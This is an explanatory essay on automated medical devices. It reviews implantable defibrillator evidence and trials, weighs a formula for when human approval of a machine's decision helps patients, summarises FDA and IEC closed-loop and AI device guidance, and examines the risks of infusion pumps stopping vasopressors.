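An electrode in the right ventricle picks up each beat, and the ICD measures the interval between beats. At 200 beats a minute, the interval is 300 milliseconds. The clinician sets the rate above which the device should respond and how long the fast rhythm must last before it does. If the setting is 30 fast beats, a rhythm of 200 beats a minute has to last 9 seconds, and many episodes end by themselves before then.

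Heart rate and duration alone cannot show whether a rhythm is dangerous, because a healthy heart may beat at 170 beats per minute during hard exercise. Fast rhythms that start in the atria, the heart's upper chambers, can also drive the ventricles at a rate that looks dangerous. ICDs therefore use further tests to distinguish these rhythms from ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles and can turn into fibrillation.

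| Test | Suggests ventricular tachycardia | Suggests a less dangerous rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| How the fast rhythm began | The rate jumped suddenly | The rate climbed gradually, as in exercise |
| Regularity | Even intervals between beats | Uneven intervals, as when the atria are fibrillating |
| Shape of each beat's signal | Differs from a stored recording of the patient's normal beat | Matches the stored recording |
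| Atria compared with ventricles | The ventricles are beating faster | The atria are beating as fast or faster |

The last test normally needs a second electrode in an atrium. All the tests have exceptions. For example, ventricular tachycardia can begin during exercise, when the heart rate is already high and the jump is small. The regularity test would also reject ventricular fibrillation, which is chaotic. So above a certain rate, clinicians usually program the ICD to skip these tests and treat the rhythm as fibrillation. This favours sensitivity over specificity, because a missed fibrillation is likely to kill the patient.

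For ventricular tachycardia, the ICD can try pacing before it gives a shock. It sends a short burst of small electrical pulses slightly faster than the tachycardia, which can break the electrical loop that sustains the rhythm. The patient often feels nothing. Medtech Insight reported data shown to an FDA advisory panel on an early ICD with this feature, covering 372 patients and 14,614 episodes. Pacing worked 90 percent of the time as the first treatment, compared with 99.9 percent for high-energy shocks. Trying pacing first therefore spares the patient most shocks for this rhythm, and the remaining tenth of episodes get a shock a few seconds later. In APPRAISE ATP, a randomised trial of about 2,600 patients published in 2024, programming the ICD to try pacing first lowered the risk of a first shock by 28 percent compared with shocks alone.

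An ICD takes several seconds to charge for a shock. A modern ICD checks the rhythm again before it fires and cancels the shock if the dangerous rhythm has ended. Unlike the wearable vest, an ICD has no button for the patient to hold off a shock, but a clinician can suspend shocks by placing a magnet over the implant.

### What regulators had in 1985

The FDA received the application for the implanted defibrillator on 26 September 1983 and granted premarket approval on 4 October 1985, according to the database entry reproduced in FDA's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (Non-Crt)* (1985). No randomised trial of the device existed at the time. The entry states which patients the approval covered but not what evidence the agency weighed. Reports that doctors had published by the approval date show what evidence was publicly available.

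In a 1983 report, Mirowski and colleagues followed 52 people with implanted defibrillators, all survivors of several cardiac arrests, for an average of 14.4 months. Outside hospital, the device's automatic shocks rescued 17 patients a total of 62 times. Twelve patients died, and the one-year death rate was 22.9 percent, or 8.5 percent for sudden deaths alone. The team calculated that 48 percent would have died within a year without the device, and that it had therefore cut deaths by about half.

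The 48 percent was an estimate, because nobody had followed a similar group without the device. It probably came from reasoning similar to that in another 1983 report from the same hospital, on 65 patients. In that report, the team assumed that every automatic rescue outside hospital had saved a life, and calculated how many patients would have survived without those rescues. Among the 37 patients who received the device without other heart surgery, 75 percent survived one year, and the team estimated that 45 percent would have survived without the rescues.

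The assumption is too generous, because some fast rhythms stop by themselves and some patients would have reached a hospital alive. The size of the error depends on how many shocks were unnecessary. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients die within a year and the device shocks another 30. The team's method would predict 50 deaths without the device and credit it with a 60 percent reduction. If ten of those 30 would have lived anyway, the true reduction is from 40 deaths to 20, or 50 percent. The benefit disappears only if nearly all of the 30 would have lived, which is hard to believe of people who had already survived several arrests. Many of the 52 patients also had heart surgery, which may have helped them. In the larger report, the survival figures left out deaths around the time of surgery that the team thought were unrelated to the defibrillator.

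The device worked well, though far from perfectly. In hospital it ended 82 episodes that arose on their own, but when doctors set off dangerous rhythms on purpose, it ended 81 of 99. Even with that 18 percent failure rate, it can help patients who collapse at home, because they would often get no shock without it.

Doctors knew much less about how often the device fired when it should not. An earlier report by Mirowski, Mower and Reid mentions "spurious discharges" among the problems the team had found and corrected. In a series of 68 patients published in 1985, 37 received 463 shocks in total, and doctors could not determine the precise reason for most of them. So when the FDA approved the device, nobody had a good estimate of its specificity in daily life.

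The comparison did not improve as more patients received the device. Mirowski, Reid and colleagues (1984), in *The Automatic Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, counted 160 implants, but their estimate of lives saved still came from the original 52 patients. King-Rankine and colleagues put the total at more than 300 by May 1984 and noted that researchers were still investigating the device's safety and efficacy.

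The FDA approved the implanted defibrillator only for people who had survived a cardiac arrest not caused by a heart attack, and for people with recurrent dangerous rhythms that doctors could still trigger in the laboratory despite drug treatment. Both groups needed a full cardiac evaluation first. These limits partly answered Lown's objection that doctors could not identify high-risk patients in advance, since people who have survived a cardiac arrest are already known to be at high risk. The limits also made weak evidence easier to accept, because these patients had a great deal to gain. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began limited coverage in 1986, according to its parent agency, CMS.

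Some researchers remained cautious for years. Winkle, Mead and colleagues (1989), in *Long-term outcome with the automatic implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, described 270 patients treated over seven years, again without a randomised comparison. *Benefits of implantable defibrillators are overestimated* (1991) objected to judging the device by sudden deaths alone. Half of the cardiac deaths that doctors had classed as non-sudden were due to an arrhythmia or the implant operation. In a British cost study accepted for publication in November 1991, six years after the American approval, O'Brien and Rushby wrote only that the device "may be effective".

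### What the randomised trials added

Arthur Moss, who had defended Mirowski in 1972, led the first randomised trial to show a survival benefit from ICDs. MADIT, published in 1996, enrolled 196 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack. They had short runs of ventricular tachycardia, and doctors could trigger a longer run that a drug did not suppress. After an average of 27 months, 15 of the 95 people with an ICD had died, compared with 39 of the 101 on conventional treatment. The FDA approved this wider use of ICDs six days after receiving the application (FDA, 1996).

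More of the ICD patients were taking beta-blockers, which protect the heart, so some of the benefit might have come from the drugs. The investigators found no evidence that this explained the result, but with only 54 deaths they could have missed a moderate effect.

Most people in MADIT had not been eligible for an ICD in 1985. AVID, published in 1997, was the first large trial in patients like those covered by the original 1985 approval. It compared ICDs with drugs, mainly amiodarone, in people who had survived ventricular fibrillation or a severe ventricular tachycardia. Its safety board recommended stopping early, after 1,016 patients had enrolled. VUMC's *NIH study halted early due to defibrillator's effectiveness*, a hospital news report, puts the reduction in deaths at about 25 percent in the second and third years.

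AVID therefore supported the FDA's decision but suggested a smaller benefit than the 52 percent in Mirowski's series. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AVID's control group received drug treatment and Mirowski's estimate was for people without a defibrillator over a single year. Still, AVID's figure would have been more useful to a patient choosing between an ICD and amiodarone in 1990.

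Later trials tested the device in people who had never had a dangerous rhythm. *Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction* (2002) reported MADIT-II, which dropped the laboratory test. The investigators reasoned that in a badly weakened heart, the scar from an old heart attack was enough to trigger a dangerous rhythm. SCD-HeFT, published in 2005, also included people with heart failure who had never had a heart attack. It assigned 2,521 patients to an ICD, amiodarone or a placebo. The ICD reduced deaths, but amiodarone made no difference to survival. CMS notes that the trial's devices gave only shocks and did not first try to end fast rhythms by pacing, so SCD-HeFT is the closest thing to a direct test of the automatic shock.

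However, the DINAMIT trial, published in 2004, found that ICDs did not improve overall survival. It enrolled 674 people with weakened hearts 6 to 40 days after a heart attack. ICDs reduced deaths from arrhythmia, with 12 in the ICD group against 29 in the control group, but 50 people with an ICD died of other causes, against 29 without one.

| Trial | Patients | Average follow-up | Died with an ICD | Died in the comparison group |
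|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT (1996) | Past heart attack, abnormal laboratory test | 27 months | 16% | 39% (conventional treatment) |
| AVID (1997) | Survivors of a dangerous rhythm | 18 months | 16% | 24% (mainly amiodarone) |
| MADIT-II (2002) | Past heart attack, very weak heart | 20 months | 14% | 20% (conventional treatment) |
| DINAMIT (2004) | Recent heart attack, weak heart | 30 months | 19% | 17% (no ICD) |
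| SCD-HeFT (2005) | Heart failure | 46 months | 22% | 29% (placebo) |

*Who Benefits From a Defibrillator*, a review of the trials, identifies competing risks of death as one of their main themes. An ICD can prevent only deaths from dangerous rhythms, so it helps least when the patient is likely to die soon of something else. The early case series could not have shown this. The shocks they counted as rescues did happen, but the data could not show how long the rescued patients would otherwise have lived, or whether people without a device would have done just as well.

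The trials also made it possible to estimate how many patients would be burdened to save one, which had worried Lown. In SCD-HeFT the ICD lowered the five-year death rate by about 7 percentage points, so doctors had to implant about 14 devices to prevent one death in that time, far fewer than Lown expected. CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* found the evidence adequate to cover many such patients, including some whose heart failure was unrelated to a heart attack. But most people who receive an ICD as a precaution will not be saved by it within five years, and all of them risk a shock they do not need.

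These trials compared having an ICD with having drugs or no device. None compared an automatic shock with one that a person had to deliver. That gap hardly matters for someone alone at home, because nobody would be there to deliver the shock. The trials provide less evidence about places where a trained person is always present, such as a coronary care unit.

### Shocks for the wrong rhythm

SCD-HeFT showed that ICDs saved lives, but almost as many patients received an inappropriate shock as an appropriate one. Investigators later examined the shocks of 811 patients with an ICD. Over nearly four years, 182 of them (22 percent) received at least one appropriate shock and 141 (17 percent) received at least one inappropriate shock, with some receiving both.

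Patients are often awake when an inappropriate shock comes, and some become anxious about the next one or avoid activities they think might trigger it. A shock can also start a dangerous rhythm if it lands at the wrong moment in the heartbeat, so King-Rankine and colleagues' device timed its shocks for tachycardia to the beat. Mirowski and colleagues found in 1984 that a shock rarely made the rhythm worse, and that when it did, the device could usually correct the problem with another shock.

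Inappropriate shocks may shorten lives, but this is harder to establish. In SCD-HeFT, patients who had received one were about twice as likely to die as those who had not. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reviews ways a shock might injure heart muscle. But failing hearts are more prone to the atrial rhythms that trigger inappropriate shocks, so the shocks may have been a sign of worsening disease rather than a cause of death.

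The best evidence on how to reduce them comes from MADIT-RIT, another trial led by Moss, published in 2012. It randomly assigned 1,500 people who had an ICD as a precaution to one of three ways of programming it. One group had conventional settings. In another, the device treated only rhythms of at least 200 beats a minute. In the third, it waited much longer before acting. The trial followed patients for an average of 1.4 years. "Treatment" in the table means pacing or a shock.

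| Settings | When the ICD acted | Inappropriate treatment | Appropriate treatment | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds; 200 or more after 1 second | 20% | 22% | 6.6% |
| High rate only | 200 or more after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Long delay | 170–199 after 60 seconds; 200–249 after 12 seconds; 250 or more after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 6% | 4.3% |

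Both new settings cut inappropriate treatment by about three-quarters or more. Most of the treatment they avoided was needless pacing; inappropriate shocks were less common than needless pacing in all three groups. Fainting, the obvious risk of making the device slower to act, did not become significantly more common.

Appropriate treatment also fell. Under conventional settings, 22 percent of patients received treatment for a genuine ventricular rhythm, but with a long delay only 6 percent did, and no more of them died. Most of those rhythms must have stopped by themselves during the delay. This is strong evidence against the assumption behind the 1983 estimates that every automatic rescue had saved a life. But the patients differed, and a survivor of several cardiac arrests was more likely to need the shock than someone who had never had an arrest.

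Fewer people died in the group whose devices ignored slower rhythms than in the conventional group, probably not by chance, so needless treatment may be harmful. The long-delay group also had a lower death rate, but that could have been chance. With only 71 deaths in the whole trial, the reduction in deaths is much less certain than the reduction in inappropriate treatment.

MADIT-RIT also complicates the case for acting quickly, because even in fibrillation a delay of a few seconds does little harm and gives the device time to avoid a mistake. The trial's settings shortened the delay as the heart rate rose. At 180 beats a minute, a rhythm many patients can tolerate for a while, the ICD could wait a minute.

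With longer delays and better tests of the rhythm, inappropriate shocks have become uncommon in ICDs whose electrodes sit inside the heart. In the PainFree SST study (2015), 1.5 percent of patients with more than one electrode lead received an inappropriate shock in the first year, compared with 2.5 percent of those with a single lead. But the risk adds up over time. In the randomised PRAETORIAN trial (2020), 7.3 percent of patients with a conventional ICD had received an inappropriate shock after four years, compared with 9.7 percent of those whose device and lead lay under the skin.

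Designs that keep the lead out of the heart avoid some serious problems, such as infections that spread through the bloodstream, but they pick up a weaker heart signal and more interference from nearby muscle. One of the newest designs puts its lead beneath the breastbone. In its main study, published in 2022, 29 of 299 patients received inappropriate shocks during an average follow-up of less than 11 months. The FDA approved it in October 2023 without convening an advisory panel (FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2023)). Unlike in 1985, the agency had a measured rate of inappropriate shocks, and it accepted that about one patient in ten would receive one within the first year.

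## The case for deciding by the cost of each error

When the FDA approved that defibrillator, it weighed inappropriate shocks against the deaths the device could prevent. Some people would judge every device this way, whether it stops treatment or delivers it. They would also ask whether requiring a person to approve the machine's decisions prevents more harm than it causes.

A person in that position will catch some of the machine's mistakes, but will sometimes fail to act when the machine is right, and will always take some time. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a general method for choosing between a human and a machine to detect failures, which is to compare their expected values. Expected value is the gain or loss from each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. It depends on how often the human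 or machine misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the gains or losses from right and wrong decisions. For a defibrillator, the calculation also needs a term for delay.

### When a person's approval costs more than it saves

Suppose a device signals a need for action in *T* patients who need it and *F* patients who do not. If the device acts automatically, all *T* patients get prompt treatment and each of the *F* patients suffers a harm *W* from unnecessary treatment.

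Now suppose a person has to approve each action. They catch a share *c* of the wrong calls, which prevents harm of *cFW*. But they fail to act on a share *b* of the right calls, which costs *bTM*, where *M* is the harm of leaving a patient untreated who needed treatment. The other patients who need treatment wait *d* minutes for it, and each minute costs them a share *k* of its benefit. That adds *(1 − b)TkdM*, or roughly *TkdM* if *b* is small. So patients do better without the person when

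*T(b + kd)M > cFW*

This formula leaves out the patients whom the machine misses. With a semi-automatic AED, they get no shock either way. A nurse who can act on her own judgement might rescue some of them, but she could also do that beside an automatic device if she is still paying attention.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Right calls to act | 100 |
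| *F* | Wrong calls to act | 5 |
| *c* | Share of wrong calls the person catches | 0.5 |
| *b* | Share of right calls the person fails to act on | 0.02 |
| *d* | Delay, in minutes | 0.5 |
| *k* | Share of the benefit lost per minute | 0.10 |

Let *M* be the harm from missing a needed shock and *W* the harm from giving a wrong one. The person's omissions and delays cause 100 × (0.02 + 0.10 × 0.5) × *M* = 7*M* of harm, and catching mistakes prevents 0.5 × 5 × *W* = 2.5*W*. Automation therefore does better unless *W* exceeds 2.8*M*. If a needed shock raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points, *M* is 0.3 of a life, and keeping the person would be better only if a wrong shock killed more than 84 percent of the people who received it.

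By comparison, a pump could increase a patient's opioid dose automatically when the patient seemed to be in pain. Waiting half a minute for a nurse does the patient almost no harm, so *k* is about 0. With the other numbers unchanged, requiring a nurse's approval adds 2*M* of harm and prevents 2.5*W*, so automation does better only if *W* is below 0.8*M*. But *M* is now the harm from a spell of undertreated pain, while *W* is an average that includes some chance that the patient stops breathing. *W* is very probably larger than *M*, so the pump should need a nurse's approval to increase the dose.

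The next table changes one of the original numbers at a time.

| Change | Automation does better if *W* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8*M* |
| Each minute costs 6 percent of the benefit, not 10 | 2.0*M* |
| The person takes 6 seconds, not 30 | 1.2*M* |
| Delay costs nothing | 0.8*M* |
| The machine makes 50 wrong calls, not 5 | 0.28*M* |
| The person catches 5 percent of wrong calls, not 50 | 28*M* |

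The 6 percent in the second row is close to the figure Stieglis and colleagues found for the first shock in ventricular fibrillation. The last row most closely matches a public AED, whose users can rarely catch the software's mistakes.

The formula also applies to an automatic stop, where *M* is the harm of letting a dangerous infusion run and *W* is the harm of interrupting one that the patient needs. For an opioid pump that pauses when breathing slows, *W* is usually small and *M* may be a death, so the pump should pause without waiting for a person to approve it. If a pump halts a vasopressor, *W* may be as large as *M*. On this view, people who would automate only the stop are often right, but only because *W* tends to be small for a stop.

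### How official rules weigh errors

Medical device makers already manage risk in roughly this way. The international standard, ISO 14971, defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, whether the harm comes from treatment or from its absence.

The FDA recommends that standard for closed-loop devices in its nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen, pumps that adjust vasopressors to the patient's blood pressure, and automated insulin pumps, but no defibrillators. The FDA describes the danger as too much or too little treatment, over a short or long time. It also recognizes that a machine can benefit patients by treating them faster than a person could.

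It suggests both minimum and maximum limits. An anaesthesia machine that controls a patient's oxygen should never supply a mixture with less than 21 percent oxygen, about the level in air. A limit on the total amount of a drug should include what the device has delivered but the body has not yet responded to, because a pump might otherwise keep adding to a dose that has not had time to work.

For much of the technical detail, the FDA refers manufacturers to *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC first published the standard, numbered 60601-1-10, in 2007. It covers the development of closed-loop controllers, from simple linear ones to neural networks, and lists ISO 14971 as a required reference. It applies only if the feedback comes from the patient, which excludes a smart pump's hard limit. The IEC warns that classical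 methods of checking software may not be enough to keep the risks acceptable under every clinical condition. A draft second edition reached the committee stage in December 2025.

Neither document specifies how large *W* may be relative to *M*. They require or recommend that the manufacturer identify both kinds of harm and show how it has controlled them. Regulators then judge whether the balance is acceptable for that device.

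### Fallback modes and inattentive operators

A closed-loop device needs a fallback mode, which it enters when it detects a fault, such as a failed sensor, and can no longer operate normally. In one of the FDA's examples, a pump loses contact with its sensor, alerts the user and goes on delivering the drug at a preset rate. Stopping is not always the more cautious response to losing a sensor. A steady infusion of a vasopressor may well be safer than none, while an opioid pump that can no longer measure breathing might be safer if it stopped.

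Fallback modes often depend on a person taking over. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider how quickly the user can react, and that the device show why it changed mode, how much drug it has given, and the patient's recent vital signs.

The person may not be ready, however. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The usual approach left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest to handle. The FDA lists four related concerns about closed-loop medical devices:

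- Complacency: users monitor the device less often or less carefully because they trust it.
- Automation bias: users believe the device's information without checking it.
- Loss of situational awareness: users lose track of the state of the patient or the device.
- Skill degradation: users get worse at decisions that the device normally makes for them.

A device that works well can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a pump keeps blood pressure normal by steadily raising the dose of a vasopressor. The blood pressure alarm never sounds, although the patient needs more and more of the drug. A nurse adjusting the pump by hand would have noticed how often she was raising the dose. The FDA therefore recommends displaying both current and past doses, with alarms if necessary.

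These concerns complicate the formula because *c* can change after a device goes into use. Someone who has approved a hundred correct decisions may check the next one less carefully, so human approval may become less useful as the machine becomes more accurate. That strengthens the case for removing the approval step, but removing it may also leave staff less able to rescue the patients whom the machine misses, a harm that the formula omits. To limit the problem, the FDA suggests simulation training in which staff experience automation failures and their own complacency.

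### Devices that use machine learning

The closed-loop guidance makes no specific recommendations on how to design controllers that use machine learning. The FDA asks manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency, describe the model and how they trained it, and explain how well their data represent the intended patients.

Such software can change after approval, and an update may alter both *T* and *F*. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new application for each change it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that, under an earlier version of the guidance, planned changes should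 be specific and testable. Manufacturers should also state whether updates will install automatically and whether they will differ between hospitals or patients.

The FDA's broader guidance on devices with artificial intelligence (AI) has been a draft since January 2025. Finishing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, apparently none of them using generative AI.

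In August 2026 the FDA published a paper on generative AI that comes close to the error-cost view. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a grid with two axes. One runs from software that only informs to software that acts autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The grid does not distinguish stopping treatment from delivering it. It also generally treats more autonomy as more risk, whereas in the AED example autonomy lowers the risk to the patient, because the person catches few errors and delay is dangerous. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as intended only for discussion, so manufacturers do not have to follow it.

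### Unknown inputs and the question of responsibility

Critics of the error-cost view can object that people seldom know the inputs when they decide. In 1985 nobody had a good estimate of *F* for the implanted defibrillator, and the MADIT-RIT trial later suggested that early estimates of lives saved had put the average *M* too high.

Manufacturers can estimate some of the machine's errors in advance. The FDA describes tests that connect the real device to a computer model of a patient, so engineers can try many more situations than in a clinical study. But *c*, *b* and *d* depend on people, and the agency acknowledges that errors in how people use automation cannot always be predicted before realistic use. It recommends recording users' responses during clinical studies, including when the device enters a fallback mode. If the instructions rely on users to notice danger and step in, the manufacturer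 should provide test results showing that they can. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) saw little progress in dividing roles between people and computers, more than 60 years after NASA had recognised the problem.

Rough estimates are often enough to decide, though. If a bystander catches only 5 percent of the machine's mistakes, *W* would have to reach 28*M* to justify keeping the button for that purpose, and large errors in the other estimates would not change the answer. The decision is harder when plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. For AEDs, researchers have since measured the software's accuracy and the delay at the button. For a new device, it may be sensible to leave delivery to a person while the manufacturer collects that evidence.

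Better data would not answer the objection that responsibility is not a quantity. If *W* equals *M*, the formula treats a death the machine causes as no worse than a death it fails to prevent, and many people would disagree. They could multiply the harm the machine causes by three. In the first example, that would raise *W* from *M* to 3*M*, just above the threshold of 2.8*M*, and the person would stay. No trial can measure the right multiplier, so two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the device.

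The formula also adds up harms to different people. Someone considering an ICD faces both the risk of a needless shock and the risk of dying without one, and can decide whether to accept that tradeoff. An AED's designers make that decision for someone who has collapsed in an airport and cannot make it themselves.

Keeping a person involved so that someone is responsible makes most sense if that person can judge the decision. A nurse who approves an opioid increase can check the patient's breathing first. A bystander who presses an AED's button is responsible for making sure nobody is touching the patient, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the software's reading of the heart rhythm.

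## Whether stopping treatment is safe

The argument for automating only the decision to stop treatment depends on the assumption that stopping it wrongly does little harm. That assumption is hardest to defend for vasopressors, because the patient may need the drug without interruption, and a pump may stop it because of an air bubble or a kink in the tubing.

### What happens when a vasopressor stops

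In septic shock, a severe reaction to infection, the muscle in the blood vessel walls relaxes, so blood pressure falls and the organs may get too little blood. The vasopressor noradrenaline makes that muscle contract again, but the body clears the drug within minutes, so a pump has to deliver it continuously. If the pump stops, the vessels relax and blood pressure drops again.

How fast this happens depends mainly on the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it. *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* (Freebairn and Hollander, 2019) gives a half-life of 2 to 6.8 minutes for noradrenaline and 30 minutes for vasopressin, another vasopressor. If the half-life is *h* minutes, the share of the drug left after *t* minutes is 0.5 to the power *t*/*h*.

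| Time since the infusion stopped | Noradrenaline, half-life 2 min | Noradrenaline, half-life 6.8 min | Vasopressin, half-life 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 71% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 18% | 60% | 89% |
| 10 minutes | 3% | 36% | 79% |

A nurse may have only a couple of minutes to restart noradrenaline before the patient loses half of the drug's support for blood pressure. Blood pressure does not fall in exact proportion to the drug level, though, and some patients can partly compensate.

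In that time she has to hear the alarm, work out which of several pumps it came from, find the fault and fix it. If there is air in the tubing, she may have to disconnect the line and refill it with fluid. If the line is blocked, she has to find the kink, clot or closed clamp, and release the trapped pressure safely before reopening the line. After restarting the pump, she has to watch the patient's blood pressure, because the drug level takes as long to build up again as it took to fall.

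The alarm does not indicate how urgent the problem is. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* (Waterson and Bedner, 2019) analysed the event logs of 1,183 pumps in Europe. On these pumps, a blocked vasopressor line sounded the same as a blocked antibiotic line. Critical care pumps produced about 2.5 alarms per infusion, compared with 1.4 across whole hospitals. Waterson and Bedner worked for the pump maker BD.

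Nurses usually restarted the infusion quickly. For four short-acting drugs that support the circulation, including noradrenaline, the median time from stop to restart was 7.5 seconds in general adult intensive care and 17.5 seconds in neonatal intensive care. The longest delay was 29.5 seconds in general adult intensive care and 63 seconds in coronary intensive care. In neonatal intensive care, it was more than seven minutes in the paper's table but more than 13 minutes in its text. The neonatal units had 513 alarms for a blockage between pump and patient in 3,623 infusions of the four drugs, about one for every seven infusions. With so many stops, even a small share of slow restarts leaves some babies without the drug for several half-lives.

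### Syringe changes as a test of brief interruptions

The flow of a vasopressor can falter whenever a syringe runs low and a nurse switches to a new one, so these changes offer a way to study the harm of an interruption that nobody would cause on purpose. *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of making the switch in 50 French patients receiving noradrenaline (norepinephrine). In one group, a nurse set up a second pump and turned a tap from the old syringe to the new one. In the other, two linked pumps made the switch automatically.

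Average blood pressure fell by at least 20 percent within 15 minutes of 12.4 percent of manual switches (24 of 193) and 5.5 percent of automatic ones (12 of 218). Some of those falls would have happened without any switch, so the gap of about 7 percentage points is a better guide to the harm from interruptions than either figure alone. Severe low blood pressure was about equally common with manual switches (4.7 percent) and automatic ones (4.1 percent). The researchers put the last 14 patients in the automatic group to reach the number of switches they needed, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

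Falls were less common at higher doses. The nurses mixed each syringe to the patient's weight, so low doses flowed slowly, and a slow flow takes longer to fill any small gap in the new line.

Blood pressure can still change sharply when norepinephrine pumps are switched automatically. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* reports that about 15 percent of switches made with a standardised automatic method changed average blood pressure by more than 25 percent. The only independent risk factor identified was a change in the drug's concentration between syringes. Earlier studies reported problems after 5 to 38 percent of switches, a range that is wide partly because they defined a problem differently.

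### False alarms and trivial ones

Line faults often interrupt infusions. Waterson and Bedner's logs, which cover whole hospitals, contain about 53 downstream blockage alarms and 8.5 air alarms per 100 infusions, though some infusions had several. The logs record what the pump detected but not what the nurse found, so they don't show how many alarms were false.

An air alarm can also correctly detect air that would not harm the patient. *An Inline System for Air-in-Line Detection and Automatic Occlusion*, a 2026 paper on a device that shuts the line when it detects air, notes that patients often tolerate small amounts of air in a vein. But a bubble that would be harmless to most people can reach the brain of someone with a hole between the two sides of the heart, and the pump cannot detect whether a patient has such a hole.

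If a line is blocked, the automatic stop does the patient almost no harm, because the drug was not getting through anyway. It may even protect the patient. Waterson and Bedner point out that damage from drugs leaking out of a vein is still the most common treatment injury in newborns, and that rising line pressure can be an early sign of it. The stop does harm when the alarm is false, or when the patient could have tolerated air in the line better than the loss of the drug.

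Infusion pumps sometimes give false blockage alarms. In FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Ivenix Infusion System (IIS), Large Volume Pump* (2025), the manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, reported that adding a one-way valve to the pump's tubing could trigger blockage alarms at low flow rates. Clinicians often use low flow rates for concentrated drugs and for babies.

For many treatments, an automatic stop is a nuisance, but an hour without noradrenaline could kill a patient in shock. *A retrospective case series and technological review of post-surgical analgesia*, published in 2026, followed 20 people who went home with a pump delivering pain relief through a fine tube beside a nerve. The pumps gave two air alarms and two blockage alarms, the latter because one patient had kinked the tubing and another was lying on it. The patients cleared every alarm themselves within an hour, one of them with help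 from a telephone hotline.

### The overdose after a blockage

A stop can also lead to an overdose. If a closed clamp or a kink blocks the line, the pump keeps pushing drug into the tubing, which stretches slightly, until the pressure reaches the alarm limit and the pump stops. When the nurse clears the blockage, the tubing springs back and pushes the stored drug into the patient all at once.

When a pump runs slowly, the pressure from a blockage may take a long time to reach the alarm limit. BD's manuals for its Alaris pump listed a delay of up to 59 minutes before the downstream blockage alarm at rates below 1 millilitre an hour. In 2025 the company found that certain tubing with fine filters could extend this delay to 1 hour 57 minutes, according to the FDA's *Update on Alert*. The same tubing could release up to 0.9 millilitres after a blockage, three times the 0.3 millilitres listed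 in the manuals.

At 1 millilitre an hour, 0.9 millilitres is 54 minutes' worth of drug. The patient may not have received more in total than the doctor ordered, but that offers little protection when the body clears the drug within minutes. Blood pressure first falls for lack of noradrenaline and then surges. Waterson and Bedner list severe high blood pressure and narrowing of the heart's arteries among the possible effects. The surge may be worse if someone has raised the dose to treat the low pressure.

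BD advises staff to close the line to the patient before clearing a blockage, and to let the pressure out through a side tap if there is one. Disconnecting the tubing also works, but staff have to weigh the risk of doing so against the risk of the sudden dose. Some syringe pumps reduce that dose by drawing the plunger back briefly when the blockage alarm sounds. A more sensitive alarm also reduces it, because the pump stops sooner and less drug builds up in the tubing.

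### Designs that avoid a full stop

Many pumps switch to a slow "keep vein open" flow after delivering the programmed volume, to prevent blood from clotting in the tube that enters the vein. This keeps the vein accessible but does not maintain the treatment. If a vasopressor was running at 10 millilitres an hour and the keep-open flow is 1, the patient gets a tenth of the dose. A patient who should have no more of the drug still receives a little. Because some fluid is still flowing, staff also depend on an alarm to know that the programmed infusion has ended. TechNation's reprint of an FDA alert lists the priority of that alarm among the faults in older Alaris software. Keep-open flow does not help with a blockage, and it would be unsafe with air in the line.

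An earlier warning gives the nurse time to prepare a new syringe or bag before the old one is empty, but it also adds noise. In the critical care units Waterson and Bedner studied, pumps gave 57 "near end of infusion" alarms for every 100 infusions. The warning is valuable for noradrenaline, but for an antibiotic the nurse may want the bag to run dry.

Hospitals can also adjust the pressure at which a pump detects a blockage and stops. *Performance Evaluation of a Novel Digital Flow-Imaging IV Infusion Device*, a 2025 bench test, describes one pump that can be set as low as 75 millimetres of mercury and another that can be set as high as 982. A low setting detects a blockage sooner, so less drug surges out when the blockage clears, but a patient is more likely to trigger it by bending an arm. Some pumps measure the normal pressure in the line and set the limit a fixed amount above it, typically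 30 millimetres of mercury. *Multi-infusion with integrated multiple pressure sensing allows earlier detection of line occlusions* (Doesburg, Oelen and colleagues, 2021) instead combines the pressure readings of several pumps.

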